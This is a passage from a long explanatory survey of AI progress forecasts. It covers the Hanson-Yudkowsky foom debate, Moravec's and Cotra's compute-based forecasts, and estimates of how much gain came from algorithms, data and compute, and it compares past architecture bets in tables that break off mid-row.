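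Current models can learn from experience in two ways. They can use information in the prompt, but it disappears when the session ends or the software compresses it. Their parameters can also be retrained, but this needs a lot of data and can erase old skills. Tworek wants an architecture that contains its own procedure for learning from experience. Anil adds that a transformer does a fixed number of steps per token, so it has to generate more tokens to do more computation. He considers this a design flaw, which the recursive models are also meant to fix. The founders don't insist on abandoning the transformer, and Anil wants any replacement to run efficiently on existing hardware.

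Other companies are building world models that generate scenes. ABC News describes World Labs, founded by computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Overworld, a small start-up that makes interactive game worlds. These firms share LeCun's interest in the physical world but may not share his objection to predicting pixels.

Pathway makes a narrower claim, about cost. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* (2026), the company says that running its brain-inspired BDH-CQ model can cost as little as an eleventh of what one of OpenAI's best models costs. Pathway tested the model on ARC-AGI-1. Language models had already largely solved that benchmark, and a 7-million-parameter network had done well on it, so a low cost there is little evidence of general ability.

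### Results that would settle the open claims

Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects full automation only around 2040, predicts that AI in 2027 will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If systems built on language models do this, LeCun's case will be much weaker. The next test of Chollet's view is ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in early 2027 to measure whether models can invent new ideas.

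The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but each has a date and a rival.

| Open claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: world models will replace language models at the centre of AI | By the end of 2028, a JEPA system beats the best robots run by language or video-generating models in an independent test with equal robot data | By the end of 2027, robots run by language-model systems fold laundry at human speed and AMI Labs has shown nothing comparable |
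| ARC Prize: leading models lack the ability to invent | In March 2028, the best models still score less than half the human average on ARC-AGI-4 | They match people in the standard setup by September 2027 |
| Small recursive models can replace large ones on hard reasoning | By the end of 2027, one with under 100 million parameters and no help from a larger model passes 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 test | None passes 50% by then |
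| Patel: human-like learning needs a new method | By the end of 2028, a new method matches a standard transformer's loss with a hundredth of the data | By then, models trained with current methods learn new professional skills from as few examples as trained people need |
| Core Automation: models need an architecture that learns after release | By August 2028, its model improves over six months of use, keeps its old skills and beats an ordinary model that saves notes | The ordinary model does as well, or the company has published no such comparison |
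| Pathway: its design is much cheaper than a transformer | By August 2027, an outside test finds the same saving at equal accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 and on ordinary language tasks | The saving appears only on ARC-AGI-1 |

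## Forecasts of general AI based on insight and on compute

Anyone forecasting when general AI (AI that can do roughly everything people can) will arrive has to decide what drives progress. Trends in computing power are the best available guide to the date if progress follows computing power, but they are of little use if it depends on new ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that ideas matter more. Others, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, have calculated dates from hardware trends. Forecasters who were right about what drives progress were not necessarily right about the date.

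### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Yudkowsky thought a small team might find a few deep insights into how thinking works and build an AI on them. The AI would then find more insights and redesign itself, going from modest ability to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours. He expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms, so the team would not need enormous computers. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996.

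Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood early that computers could help people build better computers, but his team never became radically more productive than others. Hanson concluded that tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

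The two men debated again in person in 2011. Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary from that year, that most AI successes come when hardware is cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously". He thought new architecture deserved only a little credit for recent progress, and he expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". He had also praised Lenat's Cyc, and expected serious AI projects to import its hand-entered knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought.

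### How Hanson and Yudkowsky have fared

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn judged the debate by whose followers would have been more surprised by later events, and put Hanson slightly ahead. From 2012 to 2020, the compute used for machine-learning runs doubled about every six months, and progress nearly always depended on it. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to differ so much in design that they could hardly share improvements, but most of the field settled on the transformer, and rival companies now copy each other's attention layers. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, most of which he had dismissed as "bogus".

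Some readers thought this was too generous to Hanson. One commenter recalled that Hanson had expected different skills to need a lot of separate engineering, whereas one network learns most of them from text. Hanson was right that content is important but, like Lenat, wrong about how a system would get it. The transformer's success also suggests that he underrated architecture.

Another commenter suggested that if modern GPUs had been sent back to 2008, researchers might have invented the transformer. If they had received the transformer paper instead, they might have got a long way with the computers they had. The paper alone would probably have been less useful then than it is today, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

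In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky recalled arguing with Hanson about how well AI architectures would generalise and scale without special work for every field. He had meant his claims as lower bounds, but his surprise at AlphaGo, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 made him think he must have "sorta" forgotten that. This surprise partly favours him over Hanson, because general designs did even better than Yudkowsky had argued.

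It does not help his claim about desktop computers. He has since attributed the need for huge compute to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", in a passage that 1a3orn quotes. That may be true, but it makes the desktop claim, a substitution claim with no date, as hard to disprove as McCarthy's remark about old computers. The main question of the debate, whether one AI could race ahead of everyone else, is still open, though so far the leading systems have come from large companies with enormous computing budgets.

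### Moravec's hardware dates

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He estimated that it detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

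The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up an estimate of the retina's computing speed gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach this speed before 2030.

He checked the figure against Deep Blue, which he rated at a thirtieth of a human brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain to chess. This is weak support, because later software could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, and the same reasoning would then give a far smaller figure for the brain.

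Moravec had a better explanation for why AI had seemed stuck. From 1960 to 1990, general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second because research groups bought cheaper machines. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs that read text and recognised speech began to work. He expected computers to master chess and theorem-proving well before hand-eye coordination, which is roughly what happened. He also expected social interaction to be among the last skills they mastered, but chatbots could converse fluently while robots were still clumsy.

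The hardware arrived about when Moravec predicted. Gaming graphics cards passed 10^14 low-precision operations a second in the early 2020s, although these operations are simpler than the instructions he was counting. It is still unclear whether general AI will follow by 2030.

His earlier forecast, in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, was that a supercomputer would match the brain's power around 2010, and a personal computer about 40 years after the book. He then put the brain's power at 10^13 operations a second. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* presents the 2010 date as a forecast of human-level AI rather than of hardware. Supercomputers passed 10^13 operations a second early, by 2002, but nothing like general AI had appeared by 2010, so reaching that speed was not enough.

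One reason is that a network needs far more compute to learn a skill than to use it. Yudkowsky says Moravec could not have foreseen this in 1988, but by 1998 Moravec had partly foreseen it. He suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers. If the robot's computer runs at 10^14 operations a second, a year of such training would take about 3 × 10^24 operations, or ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

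Other hardware forecasts were wrong even about the hardware. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform 2 × 10^16 operations a second in 2023. Nvidia's H100, which cost tens of thousands of dollars, performed about a twentieth of that.

### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Gwern Branwen recalls reading Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and considering it "magical thinking" to expect the right algorithm to appear once somebody had built a big enough computer. He changed his mind gradually as neural networks, datasets and the number of GPUs grew together. He also followed Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Gwern recalls Legg predicting the first generalist system around 2019, agents with somewhat human abilities around 2025 and general AI by 2030.

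Gwern saw GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, as the decisive test of scaling. It was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 and had much the same design. If scaling did not work, the results should have been unimpressive, but GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 at picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern then wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which argued that large networks with enough data and compute would keep gaining general abilities without a fundamentally new algorithm.

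Gwern also argues that more compute leads to new ideas, because researchers find most improvements by trial and error and small experiments often miss good designs. He says that a form of the residual network appeared in 1988, but at such a small scale that people forgot it until 2015. If he is right, an insight may come when researchers have enough compute to notice it. The history of convolutional networks fits this account, but such cases are picked in hindsight from ideas that eventually succeeded, so they do not show that more compute would have rescued the ideas that failed.

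He reviewed the hypothesis in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) and has since added notes, some dated 2025. In 2022 he wrote that "the curves have not bent" and thought automated theorem-proving might be close to a sudden improvement. AlphaProof solved olympiad problems two years later. He expected the largest vision models to resist images designed to fool them, but he later noted that this is unproven and that researchers have dropped the work. He thought models would learn continually without special methods, but developers do not yet rely on this. He was also interested in networks without attention, which remain inferior.

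By his own account, his most important mistake was thinking that the biggest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few months later, and its rivals rushed to follow.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the most detailed forecast from compute in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. She wanted to date transformative AI, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In outline, her method had four steps:

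1. Estimate how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain.
2. Estimate how many examples it would need, and so how much compute its training would take.
3. Project how fast spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would increase what developers could afford.
4. Find the year in which they could afford the training run.

She repeated this with several biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave more weight to the ones she found more plausible. One anchor was all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

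In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concludes that Cotra was largely right about what would drive progress, but that her forecast was probably about 20 years too late. He relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI data with the assumptions in her model and a later version of it. The model implied that effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold.

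Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra assumed that they would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch's figure was 3.0. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve efficiency on a task nobody had yet done. Even halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold gain per year.

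Cotra's forecast was known for its emphasis on compute, but it missed mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". When Crox put Epoch's figures into the later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky had attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. His argument amounts to saying that general AI becomes possible when

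H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Here H is the hardware available in year t, K is what researchers know by then, and R is the compute they need to build general AI with that knowledge. Forecasters can chart H, but nobody knows how fast K will grow or how much that growth will reduce R. The brain shows only how much compute evolution needed. He points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

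He expected developers to change methods rather than use the same one more efficiently. Cotra's model already included a rate of algorithmic progress, so he tested that rate on the past. He calculated that it implied researchers limited to methods from before the transformer could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice its compute. He found this absurd, and the fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers suggest he was right. On those curves, the LSTM's disadvantage is about 90-fold even with less compute than GPT-2 used.

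Cotra's report already contained a reasonable reply to the broader objection. Once developers can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody will probably take that route or a cheaper one. A new method would bring the date forward, but the estimate would still be useful as a rough upper limit. Yudkowsky answered that the route might not work at all. Writing before GPT-4 existed, he suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size Cotra had in mind would level off and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better".

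He then conceded that if nobody knows whether the method works, he cannot also say that its estimate is bound to be too late. He said instead that people could learn very little from the estimate, and that he separately thought Cotra's dates were too far in the future. He rarely gives dates himself, though Alexander notes that he once offered even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. In a December 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he still objected to the influence of Cotra's estimate on funders.

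Alexander thinks the change of method that Yudkowsky expected has not happened, because scaling laws have mostly held. But Yudkowsky had said AI could arrive before the 2050s either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers replaced it. Alexander thinks the first is happening, and credits Yudkowsky with expecting earlier dates.

More recent forecasts still use effective compute but no longer compare AI with the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that estimates the compute needed for an automated coder from the length of programming tasks AI can already do. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median date given by one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from late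 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Forecasters who use this method still have to guess how quickly ideas will improve.

### The driver, the date and reinforcement learning

The table scores the main forecasts separately for what drives progress and for when general AI arrives.

| Forecast | Driver of progress | Date, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999: "the most realistic estimate" for a self-improving AI to surpass people is 2020 | Expected too little need for compute | Wrong |
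| Legg, as Gwern recalls: generalist systems about 2019, agents about 2025, general AI by 2030 | Right about compute | First two close, third open |
| Moravec, 1998: computers as powerful as the brain in homes before 2030 | Right about compute | Hardware on time, general AI open |
| Hanson, 2011: content and compute, with little from architecture | Right about compute, too dismissive of architecture | None given |
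| Cotra, 2020: 50% chance by 2052 | Right about compute, too low on algorithms | Open, but probably late |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: GPT models level off near GPT-4, but AI comes sooner than Cotra's median | Too pessimistic about scaling | Open, but probably right that Cotra was late |

Reinforcement learning makes the scores for forecasts about what drives progress less certain. In August 2024 Gwern called it "the cherry on the cake", a small amount of training added to a model that had learned mostly by predicting text. Four months later, o3's results showed that it could add a lot. Models soon went far beyond GPT-4, but developers had changed how they trained them, so nobody has properly tested Yudkowsky's guess about the unchanged GPT design.

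Each side can cite this advance as evidence. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and it worked here because developers applied it to large pretrained models and used more compute, which is close to what Hanson described. But compute had not been enough on its own. Earlier attempts to use reinforcement learning outside games had mostly disappointed, and Cotra's model had no separate term for models generating longer reasoning before they answer. Alexander calls the change a kink in the trend rather than a new paradigm, though Yudkowsky might reasonably draw that line elsewhere.

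In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky wrote that even a modest change within deep learning would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by much more than half in two years. At Epoch's rate of 3.0-fold a year, algorithms became nine times as efficient in two years. Many improvements together passed his threshold without replacing deep learning.

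## How much progress came from architecture, data and compute

Cotra's forecast missed mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, but nobody can observe that rate directly. Researchers estimate how much of the improvement in past models extra compute can explain and call the rest algorithmic progress. That remainder is large, but architecture is only part of it, and probably not the largest part since 2019.

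### What remains after compute

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it. If the first model to reach a certain score took 10^24 operations and a model released two years later took 10^23, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Few models perform at the same level, so the estimates are noisy. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from this pair alone would imply that algorithms improve 5^12-fold, or about 244-million-fold, a year.

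A statistical model can use many more results by fitting one curve to AI models of different sizes and dates. With either method, the answer is a remainder that contains every improvement that did not add to the recorded compute, including new architectures, better training methods, cleaner text, a better balance between model size and data, and developers' growing skill at preparing models for benchmarks.

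Some large gains in the remainder had little to do with architecture. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Karpathy kept the network's size but modernised its training, and the error rate fell by 60%.

Other gains are partly due to uncounted compute. DistilBERT is a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute, which looks like a gain of more than 30-fold. But the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist before DistilBERT could be trained to imitate it.

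### The 22,000-fold estimate

For their own estimate, Ho and colleagues gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank. They started from the Chinchilla formula, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D, and let both become more useful with each year Y:

L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

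Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of improvement. Suppose the fit implies that better methods double the value of each parameter every 24 months and the value of each token every 12 months. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the value of a given amount of compute doubles every 1 ÷ (1/24 + 1/12) = 8 months.

The real fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year, which later authors usually round to 3. Over about ten years, that comes to the 22,000-fold gain Gundlach and colleagues cite for 2012 to 2023. But the study's 95% range for the doubling time was about 5 to 14 months, which compounds over ten years to a gain of anywhere from 380-fold to 17-million-fold.

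Compute grew about ten-million-fold over the period, which was about three-fifths of the combined growth from compute and algorithms on a logarithmic scale. Ho and his co-authors attributed 60-fold of the algorithmic gain to the transformer, or about two-fifths of that gain on the same scale. In the extrapolated breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's share is about 70%.

Part of this disagreement comes from the formula's assumption that a better method gives the same gain at every budget. Ho and colleagues also tried versions whose slopes changed over time, and these fitted almost as well. They therefore could not tell from their data whether new methods had moved the scaling curve or made it steeper.

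The difference matters because a steeper curve can produce apparent progress without any new ideas, as with the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this hardly distorts companies' own measurements, because they probably compare methods every few months at similar budgets. It is a bigger problem for a study that covers a decade.

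Parker Whitfill of MIT objected to another assumption, that all models released in the same year use equally good methods. If the groups with the biggest budgets also have the best methods, some of the gains from those methods are attributed to compute, and the fit understates algorithmic progress. It overstates that progress if smaller groups make up for a lack of compute with better methods.

One of the 2024 study's authors concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter that this criticism is potentially a "devastating rebuttal" and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. If the slowdown applies to the exponential rate, the yearly gain falls from 3-fold to 1.13-fold, and ten years of progress come to less than 4-fold. This is hard to believe, because the transformer alone gained more than that over the LSTM in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues say the same criticism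 reduces the estimate about ten times, which would leave roughly 2,000-fold if the reduction applies to the total.

### Higher estimates from late 2025

Several later studies measured what models can do instead of their loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

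C = k · ln F + b

where k sets how much extra compute helps and b represents the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving that rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much, so they put algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year.

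The result depends heavily on k, which they estimated from only four models in each generation. LLaMA 2 alone gives fourfold a year and LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold. When they followed the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was ninefold. They also assumed that gains do not depend on the budget, because they had too little data to test this.

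Aaron Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a level of capability that some model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that this compute fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes gains from post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text, such as reinforcement learning.

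Followers should catch up faster than leaders advance, because followers can copy published methods or train on a leader's output, and the first model to reach a given level may have used more compute than necessary. Scher's estimate is therefore more useful for predicting how soon a rival will match today's best model than how good next year's best model will be.

Some estimates from that period were lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and Epoch AI lists its rate as threefold a year, with a range of 2 to 40. The model assumes that spending on compute also leads to better algorithms. If so, nobody can cleanly divide past progress between compute and algorithms, because some of the algorithmic progress would not have happened without the compute.

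Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It notes that this would be strange if architecture were the main cause. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year implies a gain of nearly a million-fold, yet both are transformers and do not look very different. The newsletter suggests that better data and gains that grow with compute could explain this.

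### Patel and Han's experiment on data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested the second explanation directly by training models on combinations of published recipes and public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, with compute budgets of up to 10^19 operations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and included the optimiser and training settings as well as the architecture. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to Ultra-FineWeb, which its makers filtered with a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

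Patel and Han measured the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss would not have been a fair measure for models trained on different kinds of text. They trained some models several times to reduce noise.

At 10^19 operations, six years of improvements gave a 12.0-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better recipes. The two gains were nearly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, with data supplying about two-thirds on a logarithmic scale. Architecture accounted for only part of the 3.7-fold gain from recipes. However, the experiment doesn't measure the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, because the 2019 recipe already used a transformer.

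This is the best evidence so far on data and design, because Patel and Han changed each separately. But their largest training run used about a thirty-thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, and they expect data quality to matter less in larger models. Useless text takes up capacity that a small network needs but a large one can spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the developer of a large model has to repeat it many times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality. The benchmarks may also overstate the benefit of better data, if the newer filters select text that resembles test questions.

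Patel and Han also think work on models was important, mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As runs grow, the updates to a network can become unstable and chips can run out of memory. Mixture-of-experts layers, faster ways of computing attention and changes to normalisation reduced these problems.

Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of architecture's contribution when a design makes larger training runs possible. If a 2019 training recipe breaks down at 10^24 operations, no amount of extra compute will let it match a 2025 recipe at that scale. A design can therefore look like a minor improvement at 10^19 operations and be essential at 10^24.

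### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave outsiders their first good look at progress inside a leading AI company. It reported the loss of OpenAI's models on code from the company's own projects, measured after pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

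METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a break in these figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A standard scaling law would suggest a slowdown.

The break could have happened without a sudden discovery at OpenAI. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large amount of unused compute at once.

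Outsiders cannot easily convert the fall in loss into compute, because they do not know the floor of the loss curve. If loss above the floor follows the one-sixth power law, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 15 times as much compute with a floor of 0.5, and about 170 times as much with a floor of 0.65. The measurements may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which might affect the scores.

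Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

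A study of models that anyone can download points to the same conclusion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. Progress after pretraining may also help explain why the 2026 break appears in the loss but not in broader capability scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use the extra tokens they generate while reasoning.

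### Kaplan's statement

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's co-author in 2020, added that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer, which is less than outsiders had usually guessed.

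OpenAI's GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 but very likely took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

It is therefore no longer reasonable to attribute all progress to compute, at least if compute means the size of the final training run. But these disclosures don't show that new architectures were responsible. Neither company has published its designs, and the causes outsiders can identify are mostly reinforcement learning and data. The final run also excludes the compute researchers use for experiments, failed runs and generating training data. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

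### Hooker's argument that returns to size are falling

Sara Hooker, who proposed the hardware lottery, takes the argument against scaling further in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that making models bigger brings diminishing benefits and that training compute has become an unreliable guide to performance. Part of her case is that small new models often outperform much larger old ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, did better than the 180-billion-parameter Falcon model from the year before.

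This is strong evidence that the number of parameters is a poor measure of ability, but weaker evidence about compute. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. At six operations per parameter per token, training it took about a fifth of Falcon's compute. Testing whether returns to size are falling would require comparing small and large models with the same recipe. Scaling laws already predict diminishing returns in such a comparison, and better recipes usually help large models too.

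OpenAI's figures give Hooker some support for 2023 to 2025, when pretraining loss barely changed, but if gw is right, the company had not managed to scale up in those years. The fall in loss in 2026 counts against her. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes that fall as confirmation that pretraining still has room to improve.

### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Period | Measure | What counts as "algorithm" | Result | Main weakness |
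|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | All of pretraining, including data quality | About 3-fold a year; 22,000-fold in total | Assumes equal methods everywhere in a given year |
| Whitfill's criticism | 2012–2023 | Same | Same | Growth perhaps up to nine times slower | Size of the bias is uncertain |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to late 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | Mostly pretraining, including data | About 6-fold a year, or 9-fold for the best methods | Value of compute estimated from three model families |
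| Scher | 2023–2025 | Least compute to match an earlier score | Pretraining, post-training and copying | 16- to 60-fold a year | A wasteful first model exaggerates the gain |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Length of tasks AI can complete | Mostly pretraining | About 3-fold a year | Compute and algorithms grew together |
| Epoch AI's best guess | Recent years | Judgement based on several studies | All training, including data and post-training | About 10-fold a year | Informal, with a range of 2 to 50 |
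| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten easy benchmarks | Data and model recipe, measured separately | 12.0-fold from data, 3.7-fold from recipes | Very small models |
| Cotra and Denain | 2022–2026 | OpenAI's loss on its own code | Not separated from compute | Loss falling 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 | One company and a small test set |
| Kaplan | Recent years | Anthropic's view of its own progress | Algorithms in general | Algorithms contributed most | One company's judgement of its own models |

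## What separated the successes, and how to weigh a new claim

Better data and training methods explain much of the progress since 2019, but the transformer showed that a new architecture can occasionally matter enormously. Past cases can help forecasters recognise the next one early, though most of the signs that look obvious in hindsight were weaker or missing at the time.

### The cases side by side

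| Design | Prediction | Rival | What became of the design | Score for the prediction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987: knowledge matters more than search | Search and general reasoning | Niche | Right in narrow subjects | Rules went out of date and failed outside their subject |
| Cyc | Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987: human-level breadth by about 2004 | Learning without a hand-built store | Niche | Failed | It never learned by reading |
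| Fifth Generation computers | Japanese planners, 1982: large knowledge bases and conversation within ten years | Ordinary computers | Abandoned | Failed | Inference speed was not the main obstacle |
| Pioneer | Botvinnik, 1970: a program can play chess as masters do | Deep search | Abandoned | Failed | Chess judgement was too hard to write down |
| Deep search in chess, and search with neural networks in Go | No famous forecast | Hand-written expertise | Made scaling more productive | None to score | Both improved with compute |
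| Spiking chips | Mead, 1990: a much more effective form of computation | Digital chips | Niche | Right about moving data, unproven on intelligence | Large conventional networks gained little |
| Numenta's and Vicarious's models of the cortex | Founders, 2004 to 2017: machines that learn as people do | Deep learning | Niche, then mostly abandoned | Failed so far | No evidence that they improved with scale |
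| Capsule networks | Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017: may end convolutional networks, no date | Convolutional networks | Mostly abandoned | Failed so far | Weak baselines and dead capsules |
| Neuro-symbolic hybrids | Marcus, 2022: the best way forward | Larger neural networks | Niche and component | Right for parts of mathematics | They need rules that people can write down |
| Transformer | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017: better translation with less training | Recurrent and convolutional networks | Made scaling more productive | Right | It suited GPUs, and its gain grew |
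| Linear attention and state-space models | Rush, 2022: transformers lose the lead by January 2027 | Transformer | Component | Almost certainly wrong | Long texts got cheaper, but capability rose little |
| World models that predict representations | LeCun, 2025: dominant by 2028 to 2030 | Language models | Open | Open | Nobody has shown a growing advantage |
| Small recursive models | Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025: hard tasks do not need enormous models | Large language models | Niche so far | Right for some puzzles | They handle one fixed format at a time |

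None of these designs displaced scaling, and the most successful ones gave their users a reason to buy more computing power. The transformer's inventors made one of the most modest predictions in the table.

### Which signs separate them

The next table shows whether each of six signs could have identified the winners. Its entries are judgements about what a well-informed outsider could have known within roughly three years of each design's first serious results.

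| Design | Won a matched comparison | Lead held or grew with compute | Suited available hardware | Others replicated it | Worked on many tasks | Little hand-entered knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Cyc | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fifth Generation | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pioneer | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deep search in chess | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
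| Search with networks in Go | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
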